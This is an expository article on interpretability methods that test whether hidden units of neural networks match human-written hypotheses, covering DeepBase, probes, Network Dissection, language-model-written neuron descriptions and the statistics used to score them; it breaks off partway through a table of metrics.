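# Testing whether hidden units of deep networks match human-written hypotheses: methods, statistics and pitfalls

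## What is tested: units, hypotheses and scores

A neural network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are numbers that a training procedure adjusts until the network does some task well. Nobody writes the steps the network takes from input to output, but researchers have often suspected that some of the intermediate numbers it computes follow something a person could name, such as whether the current word is a noun, how many characters have gone by, or whether a product review is positive. To test a suspicion like this, a researcher can write it as a function that labels every input, run the network on the same inputs, and calculate how well the intermediate numbers agree with the labels. Most of this is routine, but it is hard to decide how to measure agreement, and harder to decide what can be concluded from it.

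### A network that completes SQL

*DeepBase* (Sellam, Lin and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example using SQL, the language used to query databases. A very short query might be `SELECT 1 FROM a`. The network reads a window of 100 characters of SQL and predicts the next one. On 1,152 queries kept out of training, it is right 80% of the time, compared with one time in 32 for random guessing. It has therefore learned something about SQL, but we can't tell what from its accuracy alone. It might have memorised whole queries, it might use only the last few characters, or it might have learned parts of the grammar, such as that column names tend to follow SELECT and table names tend to follow FROM.

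A network computes in stages, or layers, and a deep network has many of them. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple non-linear function (a common one replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged). Each place in a middle layer that produces a number is a hidden unit, and that number is its activation. The SQL network has one middle layer, with 500 units. The layer is recurrent, which means that its activations at each character depend on both that character and its own activations at the previous one, so the start of a query can still affect the activations at the end. Every unit gives one number per character, so the fifteen characters of `SELECT 1 FROM a` produce 500 lists of fifteen numbers.

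Now suppose that one of these units detects the keyword SELECT. The hypothesis function for this suspicion gives 1 on the six letters of the keyword and 0 everywhere else (the underscores stand for spaces):

```
S E L E C T _ 1 _ F R O M _ a
1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
```

The test compares each unit's list of activations with this list of ones and zeros. A single query is weak evidence, so the researcher repeats the comparison over a collection of queries called the probing dataset. A unit scores high if its activation is consistently high on the ones and low on the zeros. A hypothesis can also use other numbers. For example, a function for "counts the characters so far" could return any number from 0 to 100.

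Units can also be inspected by eye, without a function. Sellam and colleagues plot four units over the beginning of one query. Unit 12 seems to dip at spaces, unit 86 seems to mirror it, and unit 97 tends to rise inside the words FROM and table. They rightly describe these observations as guesses on a small string, and the other 496 units would still need to be inspected.

### The general problem

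The same comparison works for any network and any hypothesis, and the notation in DeepBase is useful for stating it. The dataset $D$ is a list of records, here queries, with padding to make them equally long. A unit $u$ turns a record $d$ into a list of activations $u(d)$, one for each symbol. A hypothesis function $h$ turns the same record into a list $h(d)$ of the same length, and that matching length is the only formal demand on it. The measure $l$ then takes a group of units $U$, the hypothesis and the dataset, and returns two things:

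$$l(U,h,D) = \big([\,s_u : u \in U\,],\ s_U\big)$$

$s_u$ is the score for a single unit and $s_U$ the score for the group as a whole. A measure may omit either one. With several groups, hypotheses and measures, the output is a table with a row for every combination.

This table quickly gets long. For their speed tests, Sellam and colleagues trained other SQL networks, with a 30-character window and 512 units by default, and derived 190 hypothesis functions from the grammar. One measure then yields 97,280 scores, one for each pair of unit and hypothesis, each calculated from up to 890,880 activations. Among that many scores, some of the highest will be high by chance.

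Some measures score one unit at a time. The usual one is correlation, which measures how closely two lists of numbers rise and fall together. A unit's correlation with the SELECT hypothesis does not depend on which other units are in the analysis.

Other measures score a group of units jointly. The standard method is to train a probe, a small model that predicts the hypothesis from the activations of many units at once. The default in DeepBase is logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability that the hypothesis is true. The group's score is how well the probe predicts on data not used to fit it, and the weights serve as scores for the individual units. A unit's weight depends on which other units are in the group. If two units carry the same signal, the fit can put all the weight on one and leave the other near zero, even though each alone would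 correlate strongly with the hypothesis.

In *I Like the Way You Think!*, a short forerunner of DeepBase, Sellam, Lin and colleagues give an example of each approach. They trained a network of 128 units to predict the next character of Linux source code and correlated every unit with dozens of hypothesis functions. Unit 53 appeared to detect comments and unit 127 parentheses. A second network, with only four units in its recurrent layer, evaluated logical expressions such as `1|0&1&1` from left to right. They wrote several finite-state machines that could do this, each a fixed set of states with rules for moving between them, and used the machine's current state as the hypothesis. A logistic regression on the four units recovered the state of the best-matching machine with more than 99% accuracy. Such a state can be encoded in a combination of activations, so a search through single units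 could miss it.

### Where the practice came from

Researchers matched units to hypotheses by eye before they used formulas. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks on *War and Peace* and on Linux source code and coloured the text by the activation of single memory cells. One cell tracked line length by starting each line at a high value and decaying with every character until the next line break. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments. One quotation cell stayed on for about 230 characters, although training could pass corrections back over at most 100. These examples made the idea of an interpretable cell concrete. But *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) raises the hard-to-answer objection that inspecting cells one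 by one rarely allows a definite or quantitative conclusion and becomes less useful as networks grow.

In computer vision, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, studied a network trained without object labels to tell 205 kinds of place apart. For each unit, they took the 60 images that activated it most and asked crowd workers to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit. For roughly 60% of the units in each layer, more than three quarters of the images fitted the theme, and in the later layers many of the themes were objects. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the crowd workers with labels collected in advance. Their dataset, Broden, labels objects, parts, materials and colours pixel by pixel, and scenes and textures for whole images. The method scores every unit as a detector of every labelled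 concept. It can find only concepts that are in the dataset, so a unit that responds perfectly to something Broden does not label will look uninterpretable.

Work on machine translation tested groups of units from the start. Shi, Padhi and Knight, in *Does String-Based Neural MT Learn Source Syntax?*, asked whether a translation network learns the syntax of the source language as a by-product of learning to translate. Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues (2017), in *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?*, asked a similar question about word structure. They trained a translation network, froze it, and trained a classifier to predict each word's part of speech from the network's activations for that word. They used the classifier's accuracy as a proxy for how much the network had learned about word structure.

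DeepBase started from the observation that much of this work repeats the same analysis. Researchers run a trained network over a dataset, record what its units do, and use a statistic to compare the record with annotations of the same data. The studies use different networks, annotations and statistics, but nearly everyone had written their own code. Sellam and colleagues looked for the software behind eleven papers and found six releases, each at least several hundred lines long and fitted to a single experiment. To check that a common tool could run such analyses, they repeated the part-of-speech analysis of Belinkov and colleagues with DeepBase. The scores for the different parts of speech correlated at 0.84 with those from the original scripts. Software incompatibilities forced them to use two different translation networks, so perfect agreement could not be expected.

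### Four choices

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) states the common pattern more cleanly. It considers how to check whether a hypothesis stated in words, such as "responds to pets", fits a unit. The unit's activations on the probing dataset form one vector, $a_k$, and the presence of the described concept on the same inputs forms another, $c_t$. An entry of $c_t$ can be a yes or no, or a probability, such as the fraction of human raters who saw the concept in that image. Every score is then a function of these two vectors, $s_M(a_k, c_t)$, where $M$ names the measure. Nineteen earlier studies fit this form, though some look very different from one another.

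Here, a unit is any part of the network that gives a single number per input. It can be a neuron, a channel of a vision network, a direction (a fixed weighted sum of many neurons), or a feature of a sparse autoencoder, which is a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a few active parts out of many. Parts that output a vector, such as the attention heads of a language model, count only if their output is first reduced to one number.

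According to Oikarinen and colleagues, evaluations of single units differ in four ways: the measure, the source of the labels, the granularity (whether each number belongs to a whole input, a word or a pixel) and the probing dataset. Evaluations of a probe on a whole layer differ in the same ways.

| Study | Measure | Source of labels | Granularity | Probing dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | share of a unit's strongest images that fit the theme | crowd workers | whole image | photographs of scenes and objects |
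| Bau and colleagues | overlap of active and labelled regions | existing annotations | pixel | Broden |
| Belinkov and colleagues | accuracy of a classifier | annotated text and automatic taggers | word | transcribed talks and annotated text |
| Sellam and colleagues, SQL example | correlation, or quality of a probe | functions derived from a grammar | character | SQL queries |

The measure gets most of the attention, but poor choices of the other three can ruin a test just as thoroughly. If the granularity is whole queries instead of characters, and every query in the dataset contains SELECT, the hypothesis is 1 on every line, so there is no variation for an activation to match. Oikarinen and colleagues insist that the data used to judge a description must be separate from the data that suggested it, since a description can fit the examples it came from and little else.

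### Four claims

Say that all four choices were sensible and a unit scores high for SELECT. Somebody will now write that the unit "detects" the keyword, or "represents" it. That sentence could mean any of the following:

1. The unit's activation varies with the hypothesis on this probing dataset.
2. It would do so on other data as well.
3. The unit responds to the thing the hypothesis names, and not to something that tends to come with it.
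4. The network uses the unit's information about that thing to produce its output.

A claim limited to this dataset is closest to what the score calculates, but the choice of measure still matters. A score based only on the images that activate a unit most strongly leaves out images that show the same thing but barely activate the unit.

Generalizing a score from one dataset to others is an estimation problem. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (Yan, Oikarinen and Weng, 2025) treats both the unit and the concept as functions defined on every possible input, so the score on a probing dataset is an estimate of the true similarity between the two functions. One can then ask how far off the estimate is likely to be, and whether a different dataset would have led to a different concept for the same unit. The paper's guarantees assume that the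 dataset is a random sample of the inputs that matter, which is a strong assumption for a benchmark assembled for convenience.

More data of the same kind does not help separate a hypothesis from its correlates. If every query began with SELECT and used the word nowhere else, then "inside the keyword SELECT" and "among the first six characters" would produce identical labels, and a unit that tracked position would score as well as one that tracked the keyword. Yan and colleagues give a more serious example, in which a chest X-ray network predicts pneumonia and the explanation points to a neuron for lung opacity, but the neuron actually responds to hospital-specific markings.

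Sellam and colleagues encountered this problem even in units they had trained to follow a particular hypothesis. They trained a small network on strings of nested parentheses in which digits give the current depth, and added a term to the training objective that pushed four chosen units to follow the hypothesis "the nesting level is 4". The digit 4 occurs only at that level, so the units could satisfy the objective by recognising the character. After altering the input, the researchers concluded that the units had done so. The ambiguity is general. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe cells in the visual cortex that respond to a bright patch beside a dark one. Such a cell carries information about an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of texture, and statistical dependence alone gives no reason to prefer one of these descriptions.

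A state can carry information that the system doesn't use. Baker and colleagues imagine a rat looking for food in a maze, with a brain state that carries the texture of the walls in an easily readable form but makes no difference to where the rat goes. In machine learning, saying that this state "represents" texture often requires only a genuine statistical dependence, while many philosophers reserve the word for states that the system uses. Much confusion comes from establishing the dependence and then saying "represents", which can suggest that the system also uses the information.

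Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, find this slide from correlational evidence to causal claims throughout work on language models. Suppose that the activations in some layer predict whether a chatbot will refuse a request. This supports the claim that refusal can be read off the layer, but not the claim that the layer computes it. An earlier layer may encode some other concept that influences both the activations and the refusal, which would produce the same scores. The paper also mentions probes that reach high accuracy on a concept even though pushing the activations along the probe's direction does not reliably change behaviour.

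Whether a network uses a unit is a separate question from whether the unit's label is correct. In the X-ray example, the pneumonia prediction may depend heavily on the neuron even though its label is wrong. A unit that tracks only SELECT could still feed into weights so close to zero that removing it would change no prediction.

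## Writing the hypothesis: rules, labelled data and descriptions in words

Every score depends on the hypothesis values as much as on the activations, and a researcher has a lot of freedom in choosing those values. For example, "This unit tracks brackets" could be coded as any of several functions, and a unit that matches one of them perfectly can match another poorly.

### Functions from grammars and machines

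When the inputs follow a known grammar, a parser can supply the labels. It breaks each input into nested phrases and produces a parse tree with one node per phrase. Sellam and colleagues turn a node into a function in two ways. The function is 1 either on every character of the phrase or only on its first and last characters. If phrases of one type nest, the sum of their whole-phrase functions gives the nesting depth at each character.

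Their example is `((1+2))`. The listing below adds `4+` in front because the outer brackets enclose the whole original string, which would make the function for the outer phrase 1 throughout.

```
                 4 + ( ( 1 + 2 ) )
outer phrase     0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1
inner phrase     0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 0
outer ends       0 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 1
inner ends       0 0 0 1 0 0 0 1 0
nesting depth    0 0 1 2 2 2 2 2 1
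```

Now imagine two units. A spiking unit has activation 1 on the two inner brackets and 0 elsewhere. A sustained unit has activation 1 from the inner opening bracket through to the inner closing bracket. Their correlations with the five functions are:

| Function | Spiking unit | Sustained unit |
|---|---|---|
| outer phrase | 0.29 | 0.60 |
| inner phrase | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| outer ends | −0.29 | −0.60 |
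| inner ends | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| nesting depth | 0.44 | 0.91 |

A researcher who tested only the inner phrase would get a score of 0.48 for the spiking unit and might well drop it, although it marks the inner brackets without error. The sustained unit correlates at 0.91 with nesting depth, so a researcher who tested only depth could wrongly report that it counts depth, even though its activation is the same at depths zero and one.

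Another encoding uses a finite state machine, which for these brackets could have three states: outside all brackets, inside one pair, and inside two. If the function returns the state number after each character, the list is 0 0 1 2 2 2 2 1 0. But the numbers are only names, and correlation treats them as quantities. The sustained unit correlates at 0.88 with this list, but swapping the names 1 and 2 lowers the correlation to 0.47. To avoid this, Sellam and colleagues propose writing one function per state, equal to 1 while the machine is in that state and 0 otherwise.

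Even then, the hypothesis has to specify whether the closing bracket belongs to the phrase. The machine leaves its innermost state when it reads that bracket, while the parse tree counts the bracket as part of the phrase. This one-character difference lowers the sustained unit's correlation from 1.00 to 0.80.

The same approach works for any program that reads its input one symbol at a time. For example, many parsers keep a stack of unfinished phrases, and the largest size the stack reaches at each character can serve as a hypothesis about how a network might track nesting. Labels from code are exact and quick to compute, and a researcher can generate them for any new input, which is useful when an experiment alters the inputs.

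### Labels from annotated data

When no short program can compute a hypothesis, such as whether a pixel belongs to a dog, researchers use datasets that people have already annotated. The hypothesis function then just looks up the annotation.

Annotations can be coarser or finer than a unit's activations. Some image datasets outline objects pixel by pixel, while others only give a box around each one. A round object fills π/4, or about 79%, of the smallest square around it, so a unit active on exactly the object would have an overlap of only 0.79 with the box. Pixel-level annotations are finer than the activations in the later layers of a vision network, which produce one activation per patch of the image. In *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020), Mu and Andreas interpolate the activation map to the size of the annotation, which blurs the outline of anything small.

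Some units give only one number per input. Mu and Andreas also study a network that takes two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Its late units give one number per sentence pair, so the hypotheses must be statements about the pair, such as "the first sentence contains the word *man*" or "the two sentences share more than half of their distinct words".

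Annotations also contain mistakes, and for rare concepts a small error rate does a lot of damage. Suppose that a concept is present on 100 of 10,000 tokens (the pieces of text that a language model processes one at a time), and that an automatic tagger gets 1% of tokens wrong, whether or not the concept is there. It labels 99 of the 100 real cases, plus 99 of the other 9,900 tokens. Now take a unit that is active on exactly the 100 real cases. Its recall, the share of its active tokens that carry the label, is 0.99. Its precision, the share of labelled tokens on which it is active, is only 0.5, because half of the labels are wrong. (Some papers use these two names the other way round.)

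Random mistakes like these lower the scores of good units, and systematic mistakes can also give the wrong unit a higher score. If the tagger called every word ending in *-ing* a verb, a unit that tracked verbs and also responded to that ending would score higher than a unit that tracked verbs perfectly.

### Combining labels with AND, OR and NOT

As with Broden, a concept missing from the list of annotated concepts can never be chosen as a unit's label. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) note in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* that methods built on fixed categories label only a small subset of a network's neurons and behaviours.

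Mu and Andreas combine annotated concepts into logical formulas using AND, OR and NOT. They take the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a scene-recognition network and 1,105 concepts, and they count a unit as active on the 0.5% of pixels where its activation is highest. They score each formula by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of pixels where the unit is active and the formula is true, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. There are too many formulas to try them all, so they use a beam search. It scores each concept on its own, keeps the ten best, extends each of these with further concepts, keeps the ten best again, and continues up to a maximum length.

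For unit 483, *water* scores 0.14 and *river* 0.08. *Water OR river* reaches 0.15, and *(water OR river) AND NOT blue* reaches 0.16. Combining concepts helps more for unit 106, whose best single concept, *bullring*, scores 0.05. The ten-concept formula, with pitches, courts and baseball fields included and football fields excluded, reaches 0.17, which suggests that the unit responds to sports fields in general.

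Across all units, the mean score rises from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten. Mu and Andreas report this 68% increase as statistically significant, but it could hardly have gone otherwise. Formulas of up to ten concepts include all the single concepts, so the best of them can't score lower than the best single concept. Scoring higher isn't very hard either. Let $I$ be the intersection and $U$ the union for the current formula, and suppose that adding "OR $C$" brings in $a$ new active pixels and $b$ new inactive ones. The active pixels were already in the union, so the score improves whenever

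$$\frac{I+a}{U+b} > \frac{I}{U}, \quad\text{that is, whenever}\quad \frac{a}{b} > \frac{I}{U}.$$

At a score of 0.059, $C$ therefore helps if more than about one in eighteen of the pixels it adds is active. That is well above chance, since only one pixel in 200 is active overall, but far too low to make $C$ a good description of the unit. Adding "AND NOT $C$" helps if fewer than one in eighteen of the pixels it removes is active, which is easy to satisfy when most of the pixels the formula covers are inactive. Part of a long formula may therefore describe the unit while the rest only raises the score. In the formula for unit 106, the sports grounds seem to describe the unit, while "AND NOT railing" seems only to raise the score. A search over this many formulas also needs a statistical correction.

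A formula can score high even if it excludes almost no inputs. In the sentence-pair network, unit 473 scores 0.586 with a formula that holds when the first sentence contains a noun and the second contains none of the words *sleeping*, *alone* or *nobody*. Nearly all pairs presumably meet this condition, and Mu and Andreas mark the unit as unclear.

They also inspected a random sample of 128 vision units by hand and judged that 69% had learned a meaningful combination of concepts, while 31% responded to at least some unrelated things. One of the meaningful units has the formula *cradle OR autobus OR fire escape*, which approximates the right hypothesis, vertical rails. The dataset has no label for vertical rails, so a person had to find that hypothesis by looking at the images.

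### Descriptions in words

A description in free text needs no list. It does need someone, or something, to turn the words into labels. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave this job to GPT-4, which also wrote the descriptions. The neurons belonged to GPT-2 XL, a much smaller language model from 2019. For each neuron:

1. GPT-4 receives short texts along with the neuron's activation on every token, and writes a description, such as "years, specifically four-digit years".
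2. GPT-4 receives the description and some texts without activations, and predicts the activation on each token. This step is the simulation.
3. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations over all the tokens.

The predicted activations are the hypothesis values, so this is the usual comparison, except that a language model supplies the labels. OpenAI's summary of the work, which has the same title, covers 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 of them have a description that scores at least 0.8, while the vast majority of descriptions score poorly.

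Simulation is expensive, because the language model has to produce a number for every token. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, argue that it is also aimed at the wrong thing when the units are sparse autoencoder features. Such a feature is inactive on nearly all text, so most of what a good description can predict is whether the feature is active at all, and the exact strength matters less. They propose cheaper tests that ask for yes-or-no answers:

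- In detection, a language model gets the description and a short text, and decides whether the feature is active anywhere in it.
- In fuzzing, some of the tokens in the text carry marks, and the language model decides whether the marked tokens are what the description refers to.

A description can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. For example, if a feature is active on the word *return* only in texts about tax, the description "the word *return*" would identify the right tokens in those texts but would also wrongly match texts on other subjects. Paulo and colleagues therefore recommend using both scores. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 with its methods would cost $1,300 or $8,500, depending on the language model used, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

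The description depends heavily on which examples the explainer (the language model that writes it) is shown. Paulo and colleagues found that an explainer shown only a feature's strongest activations tends to write a concise, specific description that doesn't fit the weaker ones. Examples spread evenly over all strengths can lead to a description too broad to mean much. Their explainer also got only 32 tokens per example, so it had little chance of describing a feature that depends on text before that window. Free-text descriptions aren't limited to a fixed list of concepts, but a hypothesis can still be chosen only if the explainer proposes it.

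Rare features are also hard to score. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, describe a hypothetical feature that is active on mentions of Socrates and of Los Angeles, which together make up about 0.01% of tokens. The feature has a 90% chance of never being active in a random sample of 1,000 tokens, in which case the sample cannot test any description of it. Most pipelines therefore include texts with strong activations, which biases the score.

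### Do high-scoring descriptions hold up?

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the best GPT-2 XL descriptions, drawn at random from the roughly 1,700 that had scored at least 0.8 (the top 0.6% of neurons). They built two sets of sentences for each description. For the first, which tests whether the neuron responds to everything the description covers, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the description, and each went into a sentence. For the second, which tests whether the neuron responds to anything else, the researchers searched a large corpus for text that activates the neuron, and GPT-3.5 judged whether that text fits the description. When a phrase spanned several tokens, they used the highest activation among them. They checked the sentences by hand and found more than 95% valid. Most of the mistakes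 involved spelling, and for those descriptions they replaced GPT-3.5 with a short program.

The descriptions had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. The neurons were inactive on about a third of the phrases that their descriptions cover, and about half of the text that activated them fell outside the descriptions. One neuron described as "days of the week" was active on *Wednesday* but not on *Thursday*, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia. On a combined measure of precision and recall, the real pairs scored 0.56 and descriptions paired with random neurons scored zero. The descriptions therefore carry information, but much less than a correlation of 0.8 suggests. However, Huang and colleagues count any activation above zero as active, so weak activations that may not matter to the network can lower the recall.

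They also explain how a wrong description can get a high simulation score. The score uses only ten texts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five random ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and the description reads "the years 2000 and 2001". The simulation is wrong only on texts that contain "2001", which are rare. If one text in 1,000 contains it, the chance of catching the error with five random texts is about 0.5%. When GPT-3.5 generates examples from the description, about half contain "2001" and the error is obvious.

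Some descriptions are too vague to be right or wrong. More than 30% of those GPT-4 wrote for the GPT-2 XL dataset contain the phrase "related to" or similar wording, as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which leaves it unclear whether pasta or mozzarella counts. Similarly, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks. Whoever turns the descriptions into labels has to decide such cases, usually without recording the decision, and the score depends on those choices. Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium, and hypothesis functions written as code already use one.

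Their second set of sentences is essential. Several other methods have a language model generate inputs from the description and then measure how active the unit is on them. All of these inputs have the label 1, which is enough to estimate precision but not recall, so a unit that is active on everything would pass. Adding random inputs as a contrast helps, but they are unlabelled. Labelling them all 0 assumes that the concept is absent, which is nearly right for "mentions of Socrates" but badly wrong for "nouns". To find out what else activates a unit, someone has to label natural inputs on which it is active.

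### Scores that need no description

In detection and fuzzing, a language model has to separate positive examples from negative ones, and a program assembles both kinds. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, asked how well simple rules could do the same task from the layout of the examples, without the description or the text.

The main test uses fuzzing results stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features. It covers 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small and 1,001 stored runs. On positive examples, the program marks only the tokens where the feature is at least 30% as active as at its peak. Negative examples have no activation to measure, so the program marks a fixed number of tokens, based on how many tokens are active at all in the positive examples. Negative examples therefore usually get more marks, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9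 for positive examples.

So counting the marks is enough. Chen's rule labels an example negative if it has exactly as many marks as the run's negatives, and positive otherwise. Its balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on positives and on negatives, where guessing gives 0.5) is 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that used the descriptions. A weaker rule, which has to estimate the number from the run's unlabelled examples, reached 0.902 on 500 further features, compared with 0.844 for the language models, in a test that Chen had specified in advance. The weaker rule's result on a small set of runs for another model, Gemma, was inconclusive.

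Simulation data has similar cues. On Neuronpedia, 91% of the stored positive examples have their strongest activation on the middle token, because the program cuts the text around that activation. Predicting 1 for the middle token and 0 for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.73. For the GPT-2 XL neurons, a rule that predicts 1 throughout the five texts with the strongest activations and 0 elsewhere averages 0.227 over 400 neurons, while GPT-4's simulations average 0.160. The rule has an unfair advantage, since GPT-4 didn't know which texts those were, but its average shows how high a method can score by telling active texts from inactive ones without locating the right tokens within them.

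The language models mostly seem not to have used these cues. Chen rebuilt the fuzzing examples so that positives and negatives had the same distribution of marks. The counting rule's score dropped to 0.499, as it should, while the accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, the language model tested, changed by only 0.001. Chen also did not find that the cues had changed how features rank against each other, but that test was weak, since it missed a deliberately planted cue in all 200 trials. The published rankings may be fine, but a score of 0.84 can't be read as proof of a good description when a rule that ignores the description gets 0.97 on the same examples.

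A useful control is to run the same scorer with the descriptions shuffled among features, so that any difference in score can only come from the descriptions. On text cut at random positions, a commercial model called Jev averaged a correlation of 0.331 using the real descriptions and 0.013 using shuffled ones.

### How far the pipeline moves the score

A cue present in every run shifts all the scores, so measuring how they vary between runs won't reveal it. Researchers often use these scores to compare types of sparse autoencoder. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) studied the variation in scores to examine whether the type of autoencoder affects them more than arbitrary choices in the pipeline do.

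They used two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, aimed for about 250 features per experiment, and changed one thing at a time:

- the corpus (general web text from two sources, Wikipedia, or computer code);
- the draw, meaning which 10 of a feature's 100 most strongly activating texts the explainer sees, with five random draws;
- the explainer (Gemini Flash or GPT-4o mini);
- the wording of the description, with three paraphrases;
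- the type of sparse autoencoder, with three types.

The table gives the percentage of the variation in scores that they attribute to each. The figures come from the paper's full table and differ slightly from those in its text.

| Model and score | Corpus | Draw | Explainer | Paraphrase | Autoencoder type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia, simulation | 38 | 50 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Pythia, detection | 60 | 20 | 11 | 8 | 1 |
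| Pythia, fuzzing | 48 | 11 | 11 | 29 | 0 |
| Apertus, simulation | 39 | 47 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Apertus, detection | 46 | 17 | 9 | 13 | 15 |
| Apertus, fuzzing | 29 | 8 | 6 | 57 | 0 |

The type of autoencoder never accounts for more than 15% of the variation in scores, though the types may still differ in quality. Some of the variation in the corpus column is expected, since a feature for programming syntax should score differently on Wikipedia and on code. Including a corpus of pure code increases that column's share. The variation in the other columns is harder to justify. Paraphrases, for example, are designed to have the same meaning, yet they account for 57% of the variation in fuzzing scores on Apertus.

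The draw had the strangest effect. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly identical descriptions, yet the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73 while the detection score stayed at 0.65. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that the noise comes from the texts used for scoring rather than the descriptions. But over about 240 Pythia features, the mean simulation score was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. If luck affected each feature separately, a mean over that many features should move by only about 0.02, so the draws probably also differed in something that affected all the features. In addition, the simulation prompt printed in the paper calls for one number per text, whereas Bills and colleagues had one per token, and correlations over so few numbers are bound to be noisy. The 50% in the table may therefore reflect this version of simulation more than the original.

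Even with that discount, a ranking from a single draw is hard to trust. On both models, the ten features with the highest simulation or detection scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance. Van der Ben and colleagues recommend repeating the evaluation with several draws before interpreting any difference, and reporting how well the repeats agree.

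These pipelines exist because nobody can write hypotheses by hand for millions of features. A researcher testing a single hypothesis can use a simpler method. A language model labels a fixed probing dataset once, without access to the activations, and the researcher checks a sample of the labels by hand and saves the full set. The text hypothesis is then an ordinary hypothesis function, and the same labels can be used to test every unit.

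## Measuring the match between one unit and one hypothesis

Once the labels are fixed, researchers score a unit by comparing its activations with the labels, and they use many formulas to do this. Two sensible formulas can give different answers about which of two hypotheses describes a unit better, mostly because they treat rare hypotheses differently.

### The two-by-two table

The simplest measures need only four numbers. Suppose that the hypothesis is either true or false on each input, and that a threshold turns each activation into "active" or "inactive". Every input then belongs in one of four cells, written here as shares of the probing dataset:

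| | Hypothesis false | Hypothesis true |
|---|---|---|
| Unit inactive | $N$ (neither) | $H$ (hypothesis only) |
| Unit active | $A$ (unit only) | $B$ (both) |

The base rate of the hypothesis is $H+B$.

Precision, $B/(B+H)$, is the share of inputs satisfying the hypothesis that activate the unit. It does not depend on $A$, so a unit that is active on every input has perfect precision for every hypothesis. Recall, $B/(B+A)$, is the share of inputs activating the unit that satisfy the hypothesis. It does not depend on $H$, so a hypothesis that is true of every input has perfect recall for every unit.

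Papers differ in which measure they call precision and which they call recall. Oikarinen and colleagues use the names as above, because they treat the hypothesis as a prediction of what the unit will do. Yan and colleagues, the same three researchers, swap them, so a precision of 0.9 in one paper is a recall of 0.9 in the other. It is safest to check each paper's formula.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, $2B/(2B+A+H)$, and IoU is $B/(B+A+H)$. Both measures penalise the two kinds of error, $A$ and $H$, and leave out $N$. Since F1 equals $2\,\text{IoU}/(1+\text{IoU})$, they always rank hypotheses in the same order. Accuracy is $B+N$, which counts inputs where neither the unit nor the hypothesis is active as much as inputs where both are. If both are rarely active, nearly all of the accuracy comes from $N$.

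A threshold throws away how strong each activation was. Other measures can use the activations as they are:

- The mean activation difference is the unit's average activation where the hypothesis is true, minus its average where it is false. It ignores the base rate. It also doubles if all the activations double, so it can't fairly compare units that work on different scales.
- Pearson correlation measures how closely the activations and labels follow a straight line. It ignores the scale of the activations but is sensitive to a few extreme values.
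- AUC (short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random input where the hypothesis is true has a higher activation than a random input where it is false, with ties counting half. It ignores the base rate and the size of the gap between the two activations.
- The area under the precision-recall curve comes from moving a threshold through all its possible values and plotting precision against recall at each one. It ignores the size of the gaps too, but not the base rate.
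- Mutual information is the number of bits that one list reveals about the other. It ignores direction, so a unit that switches off for nouns can score as high as one that switches on.

### One unit, two hypotheses

To study how quickly the measures settle down as a dataset grows, Yan and colleagues simulate a unit that is active on 5% of inputs, together with a common and a rare hypothesis. In the order neither, hypothesis only, unit only, both, the cells are:

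- common hypothesis: 0.93, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03;
- rare hypothesis: 0.9499, 0.0001, 0.0491, 0.0009.

The scores below show which hypothesis ranks first on each measure. They are calculated directly from the same cells, with the activation set to 1 when the unit is active and 0 otherwise.

| Measure | Formula for the four cells | Common | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | $B/(B+H)$ | 0.60 | 0.90 |
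| Recall | $B/(B+A)$ | 0.60 | 0.018 |
| F1 | $2B/(2B+A+H)$ | 0.60 | 0.035 |
| IoU | $B/(B+A+H)$ | 0.43 | 0.018 |
| Accuracy | $B+N$ | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| AUC | $\tfrac12\big(\tfrac{B}{B+H}+\tfrac{N}{N+A}\big)$ | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Mean activation difference | $\tfrac{B}{B+H}-\tfrac{A}{A+N}$ | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| Correlation | $\tfrac{BN-AH}{\sqrt{(B+H)(B+A)(N+H)(N+A)}}$ | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| Area under precision-recall curve | see below | 0.38 | 0.065 |
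| Mutual information, in bits | $\sum p\log_2\tfrac{p}{p_{\text{row}}\,p_{\text{column}}}$ | 0.098 | 0.0034 |

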